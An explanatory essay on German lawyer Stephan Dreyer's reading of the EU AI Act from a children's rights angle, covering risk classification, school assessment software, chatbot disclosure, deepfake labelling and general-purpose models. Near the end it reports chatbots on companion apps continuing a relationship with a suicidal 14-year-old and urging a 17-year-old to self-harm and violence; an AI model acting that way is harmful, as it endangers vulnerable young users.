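# Stephan Dreyer on the EU AI Act and risk-based regulation of AI systems

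## Who Stephan Dreyer is and how he reads the AI Act

Stephan Dreyer is a German media lawyer who works on the protection of children in digital media. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into risk classes and sets heavier or lighter duties for each. Dreyer has examined the Act in a 2025 legal report and a 2026 book chapter, both written mainly from a children's rights perspective. He finds that it provides fairly good coverage of some AI that children encounter, especially in schools, but hardly covers other kinds. He attributes much of the problem to the Act's practice of judging risk by the purpose for which a company offers a system, regardless of how people then use it.

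### The lawyer and his two texts

Dreyer studied law at the University of Hamburg and in 2002 joined the city's Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut, where he and Claudia Lampert now head a research group on growing up in digital media environments. According to the institute's profile *Dr. Stephan Dreyer*, his 2018 doctoral dissertation dealt with legal decisions under uncertainty in youth media protection. In this field, someone has to decide whether a film or game may harm children before anyone can know that it does. Dreyer worked out how the legislature, the supervisory authorities and the industry's self-regulation bodies handle this uncertainty, each with a different margin of discretion. He also studies how far regulation can rely on duties to inform people. Both interests bear on the AI Act, which obliges companies to forecast harm to fundamental rights and,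 for many chatbots, relies on telling users that they are talking to a machine.

He also holds positions in the German bodies through which media companies regulate themselves under state supervision. He is legal spokesperson of the complaints committee at the FSM (online services), chairs the board of trustees of the FSF (television) and chairs the appeals committee of the USK (video games). These roles are relevant to his recommendation to extend that system to AI.

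The longer of Dreyer's two texts is *The AI Act, its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments* (2025). The children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk commissioned it, and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research dates its publication to 7 October 2025 in *Expert Opinion on Children's Rights and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Dreyer translated it into English himself. He wrote the report for campaigners. It identifies places in the Act where children's organisations can press their case, and about a quarter of it sets out whom they should approach and what they should demand. The code of practice for general-purpose models was still being drafted when he wrote, so he discusses several of the Act's supporting documents as forthcoming.

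The second text is a chapter called "Zwischen KI-Regelwerk und Regelungslücke" ("Between AI rulebook and regulatory gap") in a handbook for media educators, Weßel and von Gross's *Aufwachsen mit KI* (2026). Dreyer takes six kinds of AI that children use or encounter and asks which rules apply to each, where the law is unclear and where it has a gap. The six are general chatbots, companion apps, image and video generators, recommendation systems, learning and assessment software, and filters or age checks. He chose this approach over a statute-by-statute overview, which he writes would be too abstract and speculative because so many legal terms are undefined.

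### The Act in outline

The AI Act is at its core a product safety law. The EU regulates machines, lifts, toys and many other goods under a scheme called the New Legislative Framework. The legislature sets general requirements, standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, and the manufacturer checks its product against these, declares that it conforms and puts the CE mark on it. Public authorities then monitor the market. The Act applies this scheme to AI but protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and Dreyer thinks this addition strains the scheme. A manufacturer can often predict how likely a part is to break or whether a value stays under a limit, but harm to a child's rights depends on the social setting in which people use a system and has no obvious threshold.

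The Act defines AI systems broadly. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce a result. That result can be a forecast, a text, a recommendation or a decision, for instance, and it can affect the physical or the digital world. Inference is the main criterion. Recital 12, one of the non-binding explanations that precede the articles, excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. Dreyer notes that the boundary is still unclear when a program makes basic inferences or picks among options set by a person, and that in theory the definition could cover an Excel macro. Among the systems children use, it covers search engines, social media feeds, voice assistants, photo filters and some video game characters.

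What a company must then do depends on where its system falls.

| Class | What puts a system or model there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A list in Article 5, which includes harmful manipulation, the exploitation of weaknesses that come with age, and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces | A ban, with exceptions for some practices |
| High risk | A role in a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a purpose listed in Annex III, such as marking pupils' work or selecting job applicants | The fullest duties, including risk management, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
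| Limited risk | Direct interaction with people, or the generation of text, images, audio or video | Mainly disclosure and labelling |
| Minimal risk | None of the above | None of these duties; other law, such as data protection, still applies |
| General-purpose models | The ability to perform many distinct tasks and to serve as a component of many systems | Documentation and copyright duties, with more for models that pose a systemic risk |

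The last row differs from the other four because it covers models, the trained components inside a system, rather than the finished systems that people use. Legislators added it late, after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, when the text was almost complete. They debated intensely which risk class should include such models, then created a separate category. The models were hard to classify because the law sorts by purpose, and a model that can do almost anything has no single purpose.

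### How children nearly dropped out of the text

Dreyer took part as an expert in one of the workshops the European Commission held while preparing the Act, on AI and children's rights, on 12 November 2020. The Commission had published an AI strategy in 2018 and set up an expert group, whose ethics guidelines of April 2019 gave children as a prime example of a vulnerable group. The group also recommended a European strategy for better and safer AI for children. The Commission committed itself to a risk-based law in a White Paper of February 2020, and the workshops followed.

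His retrospective account of what followed dates from 2025. During those years, he also co-wrote a paper on children's rights under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that governs online platforms (Stapf, Dreyer et al., 2023).

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. In *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann welcomed it as an attempt, unparalleled worldwide, to regulate a new technology while it develops. In its impact assessment, the Commission referred several times to the risks AI systems pose to children, and it cited children as one reason for the ban on manipulative practices. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position at the end of 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The two institutions and the Commission then negotiated the final wording behind closed doors, in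 a procedure known as a trilogue.

On 13 June 2023, children's organisations published an open letter titled "AI Act trilogues: the EU's last chance to protect children". Dreyer says more than 2,000 organisations signed it, and he credits it with bringing child protection back into negotiations that were already well advanced. By his own dates, however, the letter came one day before Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate, just before the trilogue began. He may mean the legislative process as a whole, which was more than two years old by then.

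The letter did not achieve much. The negotiators reached political agreement on 9 December 2023, Parliament voted for the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council approved it on 21 May. Dreyer reports that several explicit references to children disappeared during this process. Some went with the provisions that contained them, and the negotiators replaced others with more general phrases such as "vulnerable groups". Three recitals still refer to children's rights, but no binding article names those rights or the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

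The loss of references to children was in one respect smaller than his account suggests. He cites Article 9 of the proposal, on risk management, as an example of a provision that referred to children before the negotiators removed or generalised such references. Yet Article 9(9) of the adopted Act still requires providers of high-risk systems to consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18.

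For everything else, Dreyer has to argue indirectly. Article 1(1) commits the Act to a high level of protection for the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 24 of the Charter gives children a right to protection and care, lets them express their views on matters that concern them and makes their best interests a primary consideration. Lawyers interpret that article in light of the UN Convention. So wherever the Act requires somebody to weigh risks to fundamental rights, that person must weigh children's rights too. Dreyer lists about two dozen such places, and in many of them that person works for the company that sells the system. The legal argument is sound, and he calls the starting point undisputed. But he worries that in practice the duty is "invisible", and that an engineer who reads only the articles may never discover it.

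### Purpose as a measure of risk

Dreyer states his central objection most plainly in the chapter for Weßel and von Gross. He writes that the Act does address AI systems as such, but ties its requirements to abstract risks that follow from a system's basic purpose rather than to the concrete risks that arise in practice.

He opens that chapter with an imagined case. A youth worker notices that a 13-year-old at the centre spends every afternoon with a chatbot, talking less about homework than about his loneliness, his fear of school and his anger at classmates and parents. Dreyer says that whether the law protects the boy depends on the circumstances, and that it often does too little in cases like this one. The objection explains much of this shortfall. If the provider offers the chatbot as a general assistant, the boy's use of it as a confidant changes neither its intended purpose nor its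 risk class. If the provider had sold similar software to mark his essays, the high-risk duties would normally have applied from the first day.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The high-risk list is based on lawmakers' advance judgement of which purposes tend to be dangerous. A provider starts from that list without first estimating the probability or severity of harm for the people who will actually use the product.

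Actual risk is considered later, but mostly as a reason to take a system out of the high-risk class. A provider whose system has a listed purpose can argue that the system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. The classification rules have no step for adding an unlisted system because of what its users do with it. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the existing areas, and a new area needs new legislation. Dreyer says that unless the legislature amends the Act, it cannot adequately deal with newly discovered risks to children from self-care apps, fitness apps and conversational assistants for people in distress.

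Dreyer describes two provisions of the Act that limit this objection. The ban on exploiting age-related weaknesses covers systems that distort a person's behaviour, even unintentionally, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider must also analyse foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and keep monitoring for new risks after the sale. His criticism is therefore strongest when applied to how systems are classified as high-risk, because a system's purpose determines whether anyone has to do this fuller analysis.

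Using purpose as a test also has some merit. A company knows what it is selling before the sale, but it cannot know everything that millions of teenagers will do with it. A law that waited for evidence of use would leave the first users unprotected, and companies would not know in advance which rules applied to them. Dreyer also wants the check to happen before release, but he wants providers to examine the likely effects on children, rather than the system's purpose, whenever children can use the system.

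Dreyer himself reports a defence of the Act's broad definition of AI, which he attributes to the lawyers Daniel Becker and Daniel Feuerstack. They argue that the breadth does no harm because duties vary with risk and later provisions narrow the law again. Dreyer cautions that companies with simple automated processes may spend a good deal of money finding out whether the Act covers them. Otherwise he mostly accepts the definition, which he thinks can at least cover the many forms AI now takes. But Becker and Feuerstack are responding to the complaint that the Act regulates too much, while Dreyer is concerned that it regulates too little. If the later narrowing depends on a system's purpose, the boy's chatbot meets the broad definition but carries light duties.

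Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who had no part in Dreyer's project, judged the Act's basic design more kindly. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they thought that different rules for different levels of risk "make sense", but warned that some provisions might largely fail to achieve their stated goals. They were reading the first draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Their view is compatible with Dreyer's, since one can accept graded duties and still doubt the scale the legislature uses to grade them. Dreyer cites the American law professor Margot Kaminski among the critics who doubt that risk regulation suits AI at all, and Martin Ebers on the rigidity of the Act's categories.

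David Roth-Isigkeit, whom Dreyer quotes in a footnote, points out that the Act has different elements of risk regulation rather than a single risk-based approach. Some of the bans depend partly on a system's effects, the high-risk list depends on its purpose, the disclosure duties depend on what it does, and the rules for models depend on what a model can do. Dreyer's objection fits the high-risk list best. It matters for chatbots and companion apps because they usually have no purpose on that list, so most of the rules that apply to them are lighter ones.

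## Learning and exam software: the high-risk category

The Act's high-risk list covers software that admits, marks or monitors pupils, but not most chatbots. In his chapter for Weßel and von Gross, Dreyer finds the law stricter for this software than for any of the other five kinds of AI he examines. He is right about the text of the law, but most of these strict rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, lawmakers used the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the duties for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

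### How school software becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III. Point 3 of that annex covers education and vocational training and names four uses:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what someone learns next
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
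- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Dreyer points out that a system counts as high-risk if its provider designates it for one of these uses. Nobody has to show that it has harmed a pupil. Lawmakers explain in recital 56 that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and working life and, if badly designed, can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

Dreyer cites the English exam scandal of 2020 as a warning. After the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to calculate A-level grades, the school-leaving results that decide university places. Dreyer writes that it assigned grades by postcode and systematically marked down pupils from disadvantaged districts. In fact it relied mainly on each school's past results and on teachers' rankings of their pupils, which held back strong pupils at schools with weak records.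 It is doubtful whether the Act would have covered the case, because Ofqual's statisticians had fixed the formula in advance and recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

### What the provider and the school must do

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the system itself. The provider of a system that marks essays, for example, must manage risks throughout the product's life (Article 9) and examine the training data for bias, such as bias against pupils who learned the language late (Article 10). The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and tell schools how accurate the system is and where it fails (Articles 11 to 13). A teacher must be able to understand the system's output and override it (Article 14), and the system must be accurate, robust and secure (Article 15). Before selling the system, the provider completes a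 conformity assessment, registers the system in an EU database and puts the CE mark on it.

The school has its own duties as deployer. It must put competent staff in charge of oversight, keep the logs and report incidents to the provider. A public school must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Dreyer and the legal scholar Wolfgang Schulz examined how far the GDPR can protect the interests of individuals, groups and society when decisions are automated, in a 2018 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

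For schools, the main limit of Article 22 is that it covers only fully automated decisions. If a teacher genuinely reviews the software's mark, the prohibition does not apply, but the AI Act's duties would. A teacher's signature alone may not be enough to avoid the prohibition. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. Someone could make the same argument against a school that adopts every mark the software suggests.

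Neither law settles who is liable for a wrong mark. Dreyer asks whether it is the provider, the school or the teacher, and notes that the Commission has withdrawn its planned directive on AI liability.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Dreyer therefore overstates the ban when he writes in the same chapter that the Act "completely" bans emotion recognition in education. The exception could cover a therapeutic tool for a pupil who has trouble expressing feelings, but not a camera that tells a teacher which pupils look bored, even if it improves the lesson.

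The definition of emotion narrows the ban further. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the ban does not cover software that only detects tiredness. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A tutoring program that infers frustration from the content of a pupil's typed answers would therefore be allowed under the ban. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, while the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

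### One learning app, two answers

Suppose a company wants to sell schools a maths app for pupils aged 11 to 14. The app records a pupil's answers, estimates which topics the pupil has mastered and chooses the next exercise. It evaluates learning outcomes and uses them to steer learning, so its purpose is on the list.

The company can now look for an exemption. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, and Recital 53 gives examples of each.

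| Condition | Example in the recital | Does the maths app meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents | No, estimating a pupil's level is a substantive judgement |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Improving the language of a finished draft | No, the app works before the teacher has judged anything |
| It detects patterns in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence them without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks deviate from that teacher's usual pattern | No, the app assesses pupils |
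| It performs a preparatory task for a listed assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files | Arguably, if the teacher alone sets the mark |

Dreyer reverses the third condition in his English report. He lists systems that "replace or influence" an earlier human assessment without proper review as exempt, but the Act exempts only systems that are not meant to do this.

The company's best argument is the fourth condition, and the last sentence of Article 6(3) probably defeats it. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, interests or behaviour. That list of aspects is open-ended. An app that keeps a running estimate of what a particular child can do fits the definition well. (The recital's own example is awkward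 here, since software that tracks a teacher's marking habits arguably profiles the teacher.)

Dreyer argues that surveillance and evaluation at school affect so many children's rights that a strict standard must apply and such systems must typically count as high-risk. He would give providers more latitude with adults in vocational training. He does not mention the profiling rule in his account of the exemptions, but it leads to much the same result. It is also a firmer basis for his conclusion, because a company can apply it without weighing any rights.

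Now the company offers the same app to parents for practice at home. Dreyer treats voluntary learning apps outside school as a grey area, and the wording of point 3(b) helps to explain why. Point 3(b) covers the evaluation of learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" of people in educational institutions. If the reference to institutions limits the whole sentence, the home version is not on the list. If it limits only the part about steering, any app that evaluates learning could be high-risk, even at home. The narrower reading seems more plausible, because lawmakers listed education for its effect on people's careers, and home practice rarely determines those. On that reading, the same app is high-risk when offered to schools but not when offered to parents.

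A teacher might then use the home version to set marks. Under Article 25, whoever gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so the school would take on the company's duties. The amended article obliges the original company to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the school with duties it has no means of fulfilling.

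### Who checks the company's answer

In all these cases, the company first decides whether its system is exempt. Dreyer objects that "no significant risk" is a vague test and that the classification of many systems will remain uncertain. The company also has a financial interest in claiming an exemption. It must record its reasoning before the sale and register the exempted system. An authority can demand the record, overrule the company, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

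The Omnibus weakened one of these safeguards. The European Union still requires providers to register exempted systems, but it deleted two items from the form, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. A children's organisation that consults the database can see which exemption a company relies on, but not why the company thinks it applies. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

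The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines with practical examples, which were meant to make the test more predictable. When lawmakers adopted the Omnibus in July, they still cited delayed guidance as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They postponed the rest of Article 6 but not the Commission's obligation to produce the guidelines.

A company that accepts the high-risk label usually also carries out the conformity assessment itself. For everything on the list except biometric systems, Article 43(2) prescribes an internal procedure in which the provider verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that its documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and that it developed the system as documented. No outside body examines an essay-marking program before schools buy it. Lawmakers explained in recital 125 that certifiers came from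 product safety and had little experience with risks of this kind, so external checks should stay limited "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend these checks to other listed systems without new legislation, a power Dreyer mentions.

Dreyer objects that the Commission can add new uses to Annex III but not new areas. This objection is weaker for education than for other fields because education is already a listed area. The Commission could, for example, add software that predicts which pupils will drop out if it found the risks comparable to those of the uses already listed.

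### Standards and the meaning of acceptable risk

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard then also takes precedence over any common specifications the Commission has adopted as a stopgap.

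This works well when engineers can measure the hazard. Under Article 9(5), however, the provider of an essay-marking system must reduce the remaining risks until they are "acceptable". Someone has to decide how many pupils a program may wrongly fail, and whether it may make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Dreyer cites several scholars, including Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who doubt that technical committees have the expertise or democratic legitimacy for such decisions. He adds that civil society can take part in this work only through three organisations, which represent consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. None of them specialises in children.

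A parliament could hardly write test procedures for exam-marking software itself. Standards are voluntary, so a company may prove compliance in another way. But the presumption of conformity makes following the standard by far the safest option, so most companies will probably treat it as law. Dreyer's concern is justified for questions such as acceptable risk, but much less so for logging formats or security tests.

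According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so the maths company still has no harmonised standard for assessing risks to pupils.

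### Gateways for children's rights

No binding article names children's rights, so Dreyer looks for "gateways", provisions through which those rights can still influence these decisions. The broadest is Article 1(1), read with Article 24 of the EU Charter. Recital 48 supports him directly on classification, because it makes the impact on fundamental rights particularly relevant to whether a system is high-risk and singles out the specific rights of children. A company that assesses its app under Article 6(3) with an average adult in mind is therefore applying the wrong standard.

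Another gateway is Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. It could apply to a learning app that pressures nine-year-olds into buying extras, but only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Dreyer notes that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also protects children from milder exploitation. He hopes that a child-sensitive interpretation can narrow the gap, but the words "significant harm" leave limited room for that.

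For systems already classified as high-risk, Article 9 is the most practical way to address children's rights, because the provider's analysis of foreseeable risks has to include risks to those rights. Dreyer thinks many companies will struggle with this because manufacturers have traditionally not had to assess how their products affect other people's fundamental rights, and AI providers often cannot fully explain how their systems reach a result.

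He derives five goals for children's organisations from this analysis:

1. Make providers aware that children's rights are a mandatory part of their assessments.
2. Get child-specific requirements into standards, guidelines and the Commission's delegated acts.
3. Develop a common method for assessing risks to children.
4. Persuade supervisory and certification bodies to set up specialised units.
5. Work towards amending the Act, so that it names children's rights and allows the high-risk list to grow more flexibly.

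Under the fifth goal he also wants a way for children's organisations to complain to market surveillance authorities. Article 85 already gives that right to any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement.

### The delay and the case for simpler rules

Dreyer's chapter does not mention the postponement. He last checked its online sources on 8 July 2026, the date of the Omnibus. In December 2026, a school may not use software that infers pupils' emotions, and the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. But the duties on data quality, human oversight and risk management do not yet bind the company that sells the school a marking program. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, these duties start even later, on 2 August 2028.

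The European Union says in the recitals of the Omnibus that it delayed the rules because standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Most European companies are small, and a start-up with a maths app would have had to design its own risk management with no standard to follow and perhaps no authority to ask, then possibly redo the work once the standards appeared. Lawmakers also simplified some paperwork permanently. The original Act let small and medium-sized firms use a shorter form for technical documentation. The Omnibus extends that option to somewhat larger companies and lets a public school reuse parts of its data protection assessment when it examines effects on fundamental rights.

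Lawmakers maintain that none of this lowers the level of protection. That is plausible for the shorter forms but hard to accept for the delay, because a pupil whom a program marks wrongly in spring 2027 is not protected by an oversight duty that begins that December. Dreyer wants stronger protection, with a check on children's rights before release and more systems subject to the strict rules. But he agrees with the companies that the duties are too vague to apply without further guidance, and he calls more specification and support indispensable for legal certainty.

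Under Article 111(2), a system on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 is exempt from them until its provider significantly changes the design. The first unit's sale date applies to all later units of the same type and model, so a company could launch a marking program in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. If the company intends the program for public authorities, which should include most state schools, it must comply by 2 August 2030.

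## Chatbots, companion apps and deepfakes: transparency and general-purpose models

The 13-year-old in Dreyer's opening example spends his afternoons telling a chatbot about his loneliness and his fear of school. The AI Act requires the chatbot's provider to make clear to him that he is talking to a machine, and to mark the chatbot's text in a machine-readable way. If the provider also built the underlying model, it must document that model and, if the model is among the most capable, look for large-scale risks. Dreyer finds no fixed duty, in the Act or other law, to verify the boy's age or adapt the answers to his stage of development.

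In his chapter for Weßel and von Gross, Dreyer cites the 2025 JIM study, a German survey of media use among 12- to 19-year-olds. It found that 91% used AI tools, 29 percentage points more than a year earlier. Some 84% had used ChatGPT, half of them several times a week, and it had become their most important source of information after Google. They used it mainly for school. The figures therefore roughly indicate how many young people the rules affect, but not how many confide in a chatbot as this boy does.

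### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), interprets this exception narrowly, so that a provider cannot rely on it if the general public, including children, can use the system. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but authorities and companies will probably follow them.

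The notice must come no later than the first interaction, in words a child can understand. A line in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant". One prominent notice usually suffices, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for children, for conversations in which users may be in emotional distress, and for AI companions that users may become attached to. The system must also identify itself when somebody asks what it is or seems confused about that.

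Those reminders fit the boy's situation better than anything else in Article 50, but he probably already knows that he is talking to a program. The Commission explains that the duty should help people judge how far to trust a system and avoid relying on it too much. This may help a pupil who takes an invented answer for a fact, but it does less for a lonely boy who prefers the chatbot because it always has time for him. Dreyer calls the legal safeguards around chatbots rather thin because they rely more on transparency than on protection.

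### Marking and labelling the output

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission treats these as separate tasks, so a company that adds an invisible watermark must also give people a way to detect it. Spellchecking, translation and other standard editing are exempt. If a chatbot writes a pupil's essay, the chatbot's provider must mark the text, but the Act does not require the pupil to declare it.

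The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 gives the details. Schreiber and Steyer list its main requirements in *Fit & proper AI* (2026), a presentation for the Austrian regulator RTR. Signatories should use electronic signatures and timestamps, add invisible watermarks, protect the marks against removal and normally offer free detection. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026).

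Article 50(4) also requires deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, to label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without any tool. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles an "existing" person, thing, place or event and that people would mistake for genuine. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly enough that a realistic person who never lived can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. If the foreseeable audience includes children, it may be enough that the content would fool them. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a discreet notice.

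Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems that were already on the market. The only transition period was for marking and detection under Article 50(2), where providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has just passed. Nobody has to label deepfakes from before August. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure.

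### Who must label, and what happens after sharing

One of the two doubts Dreyer raises about these duties in his English report is that they apply to the output, but the provider can label it only when the system produces it. The Act does not specify how far anyone's duty extends once other people share the content, and he infers that nobody has to make sure it stays labelled.

The European Commission agrees in substance. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the Act does not require this. A deployer must plan for the audience it can reasonably foresee, for example through contracts with its distributors, but is not responsible for what strangers later do with the content.

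The gap is smaller for the invisible mark than for the visible label. A robust mark has to survive common alterations and deliberate attacks, so a platform should still be able to detect it after several people have reposted a video. Whether the platform then tells its users falls mostly under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

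Dreyer also doubts whether an ordinary user counts as a deployer. He reports that lawyers generally think people who make deepfakes may qualify. He objects that end users are the main group the Act protects, and that deployers' other duties, such as oversight and logging, hardly suit them. He also points to Article 2(10), which exempts purely personal, non-professional use.

According to Conventus Law, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 did not exempt a deepfake of a local mayor that someone shares on social media to criticise policy decisions. The final guidelines instead list individuals who generate deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media as an example of exempt use. Regular economic gain makes an activity professional.

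| Person or company | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Company that offers the video generator | Machine-readable mark and a means of detection |
| Pupil who makes the video for fun and posts it | None |
| Influencer who makes it for a paid advertisement | Visible label |
| Platform that only hosts it | None, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks and labels |

Dreyer was therefore right to doubt that every user is a deployer, but this means that a large share of the deepfakes children see do not have to carry a visible label. The labelling duty also does nothing about sexualised deepfakes of classmates, which he describes in the chapter for Weßel and von Gross as a growing problem in schools. A label would not help these victims much, because such an image can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake.

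German criminal law covers part of this problem. It punishes realistic AI-generated depictions of child sexual abuse even if they show no real child. Dreyer thinks the offences of insult, defamation and violation of intimate privacy do not adequately capture what happens to a pupil when someone digitally falsifies their body, and he notes that lawmakers are discussing a new offence. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has also prohibited "nudification" apps, which generate nude images of people from ordinary photos, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as Digital Policy Alert records in *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems*.

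### The models behind the chatbots

Articles 51 to 56 regulate general-purpose models, whatever product they end up in, and have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also publish a detailed summary of the training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties help other companies, authorities and copyright holders more than they help a child using the finished chatbot.

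Providers have further duties if their model poses a systemic risk. Article 51 bases this category on "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. Unless this argument succeeds, it must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

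Dreyer reports that the computer scientist Sara Hooker and others criticize computing power as a poor measure of danger. Developers can use more efficient training methods to build compact models that stay below the threshold and still pose substantial risks. Companion apps are a plausible example, since a model probably does not need to be among the world's best to play an affectionate character convincingly.

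A model below the threshold can still enter the category if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and benchmark performance, as well as its numbers of business users and registered end users. Dreyer describes the criteria as technical, which fits most of them but not the user numbers. The Commission can amend the threshold and the criteria.

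The Commission can therefore still designate a small model with millions of teenage users, but it would have to notice the model and make a case, whereas the threshold applies automatically. This is also the best argument for counting operations, which a company can do before release, just as it can state its product's purpose. The threshold makes sense as a first filter, and the criticism mainly shows how much depends on the Commission using its power to designate models below it.

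Even for the largest models, the duty to look for risks may not cover one boy's emotional dependence. In the chapter for Weßel and von Gross, Dreyer writes that a provider who finds particular risks in minors' use of its model must address them. The Act's wording supports a narrower duty, limited to systemic risks. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Emotional dependence might qualify as a public health risk, but only if it affected very many teenagers.

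Dreyer observes that the large providers respond mainly by estimating users' ages to exclude those who are too young. These methods are unreliable, and teenagers turned away by one company may move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Data protection law also requires parental consent, usually for users under 16 in Germany, but Dreyer says companies have so far interpreted their duty to establish age very cautiously.

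### Companion apps

Dreyer sees the widest gap between use and law in companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika, Kindroid and Chai. He describes them as simulated relationships that companies explicitly design to create emotional closeness, imitate empathy and encourage attachment. The apps lack the natural limits of a relationship with a human friend, who gets tired or has needs of their own. Dreyer cites a 2025 survey by the US organisation Common Sense Media in which a third of teenagers found conversations with AI as satisfying as those with real friends.

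Dreyer illustrates the danger with a case from Florida. Citing a report in *Der Spiegel*, he writes that a 14-year-old formed an intense emotional attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and took his own life in February 2024. The chatbot had apparently continued the fantasy relationship after the boy expressed specific suicidal intentions. More cases followed in December 2024, including one in which a chatbot had suggested to an autistic 17-year-old that he harm himself and use violence against his parents. Character.AI settled with the 14-year-old's family in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was legally responsible for his death.

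In Dreyer's view, the danger comes more from the relationship than from any single message, and the AI Act does not address this kind of risk because it classifies systems by area of use. Companionship is not on its high-risk list. The GDPR protects the boy's data but does not keep him from becoming dependent on the app. Lawyers disagree on whether platform and media law cover such apps.

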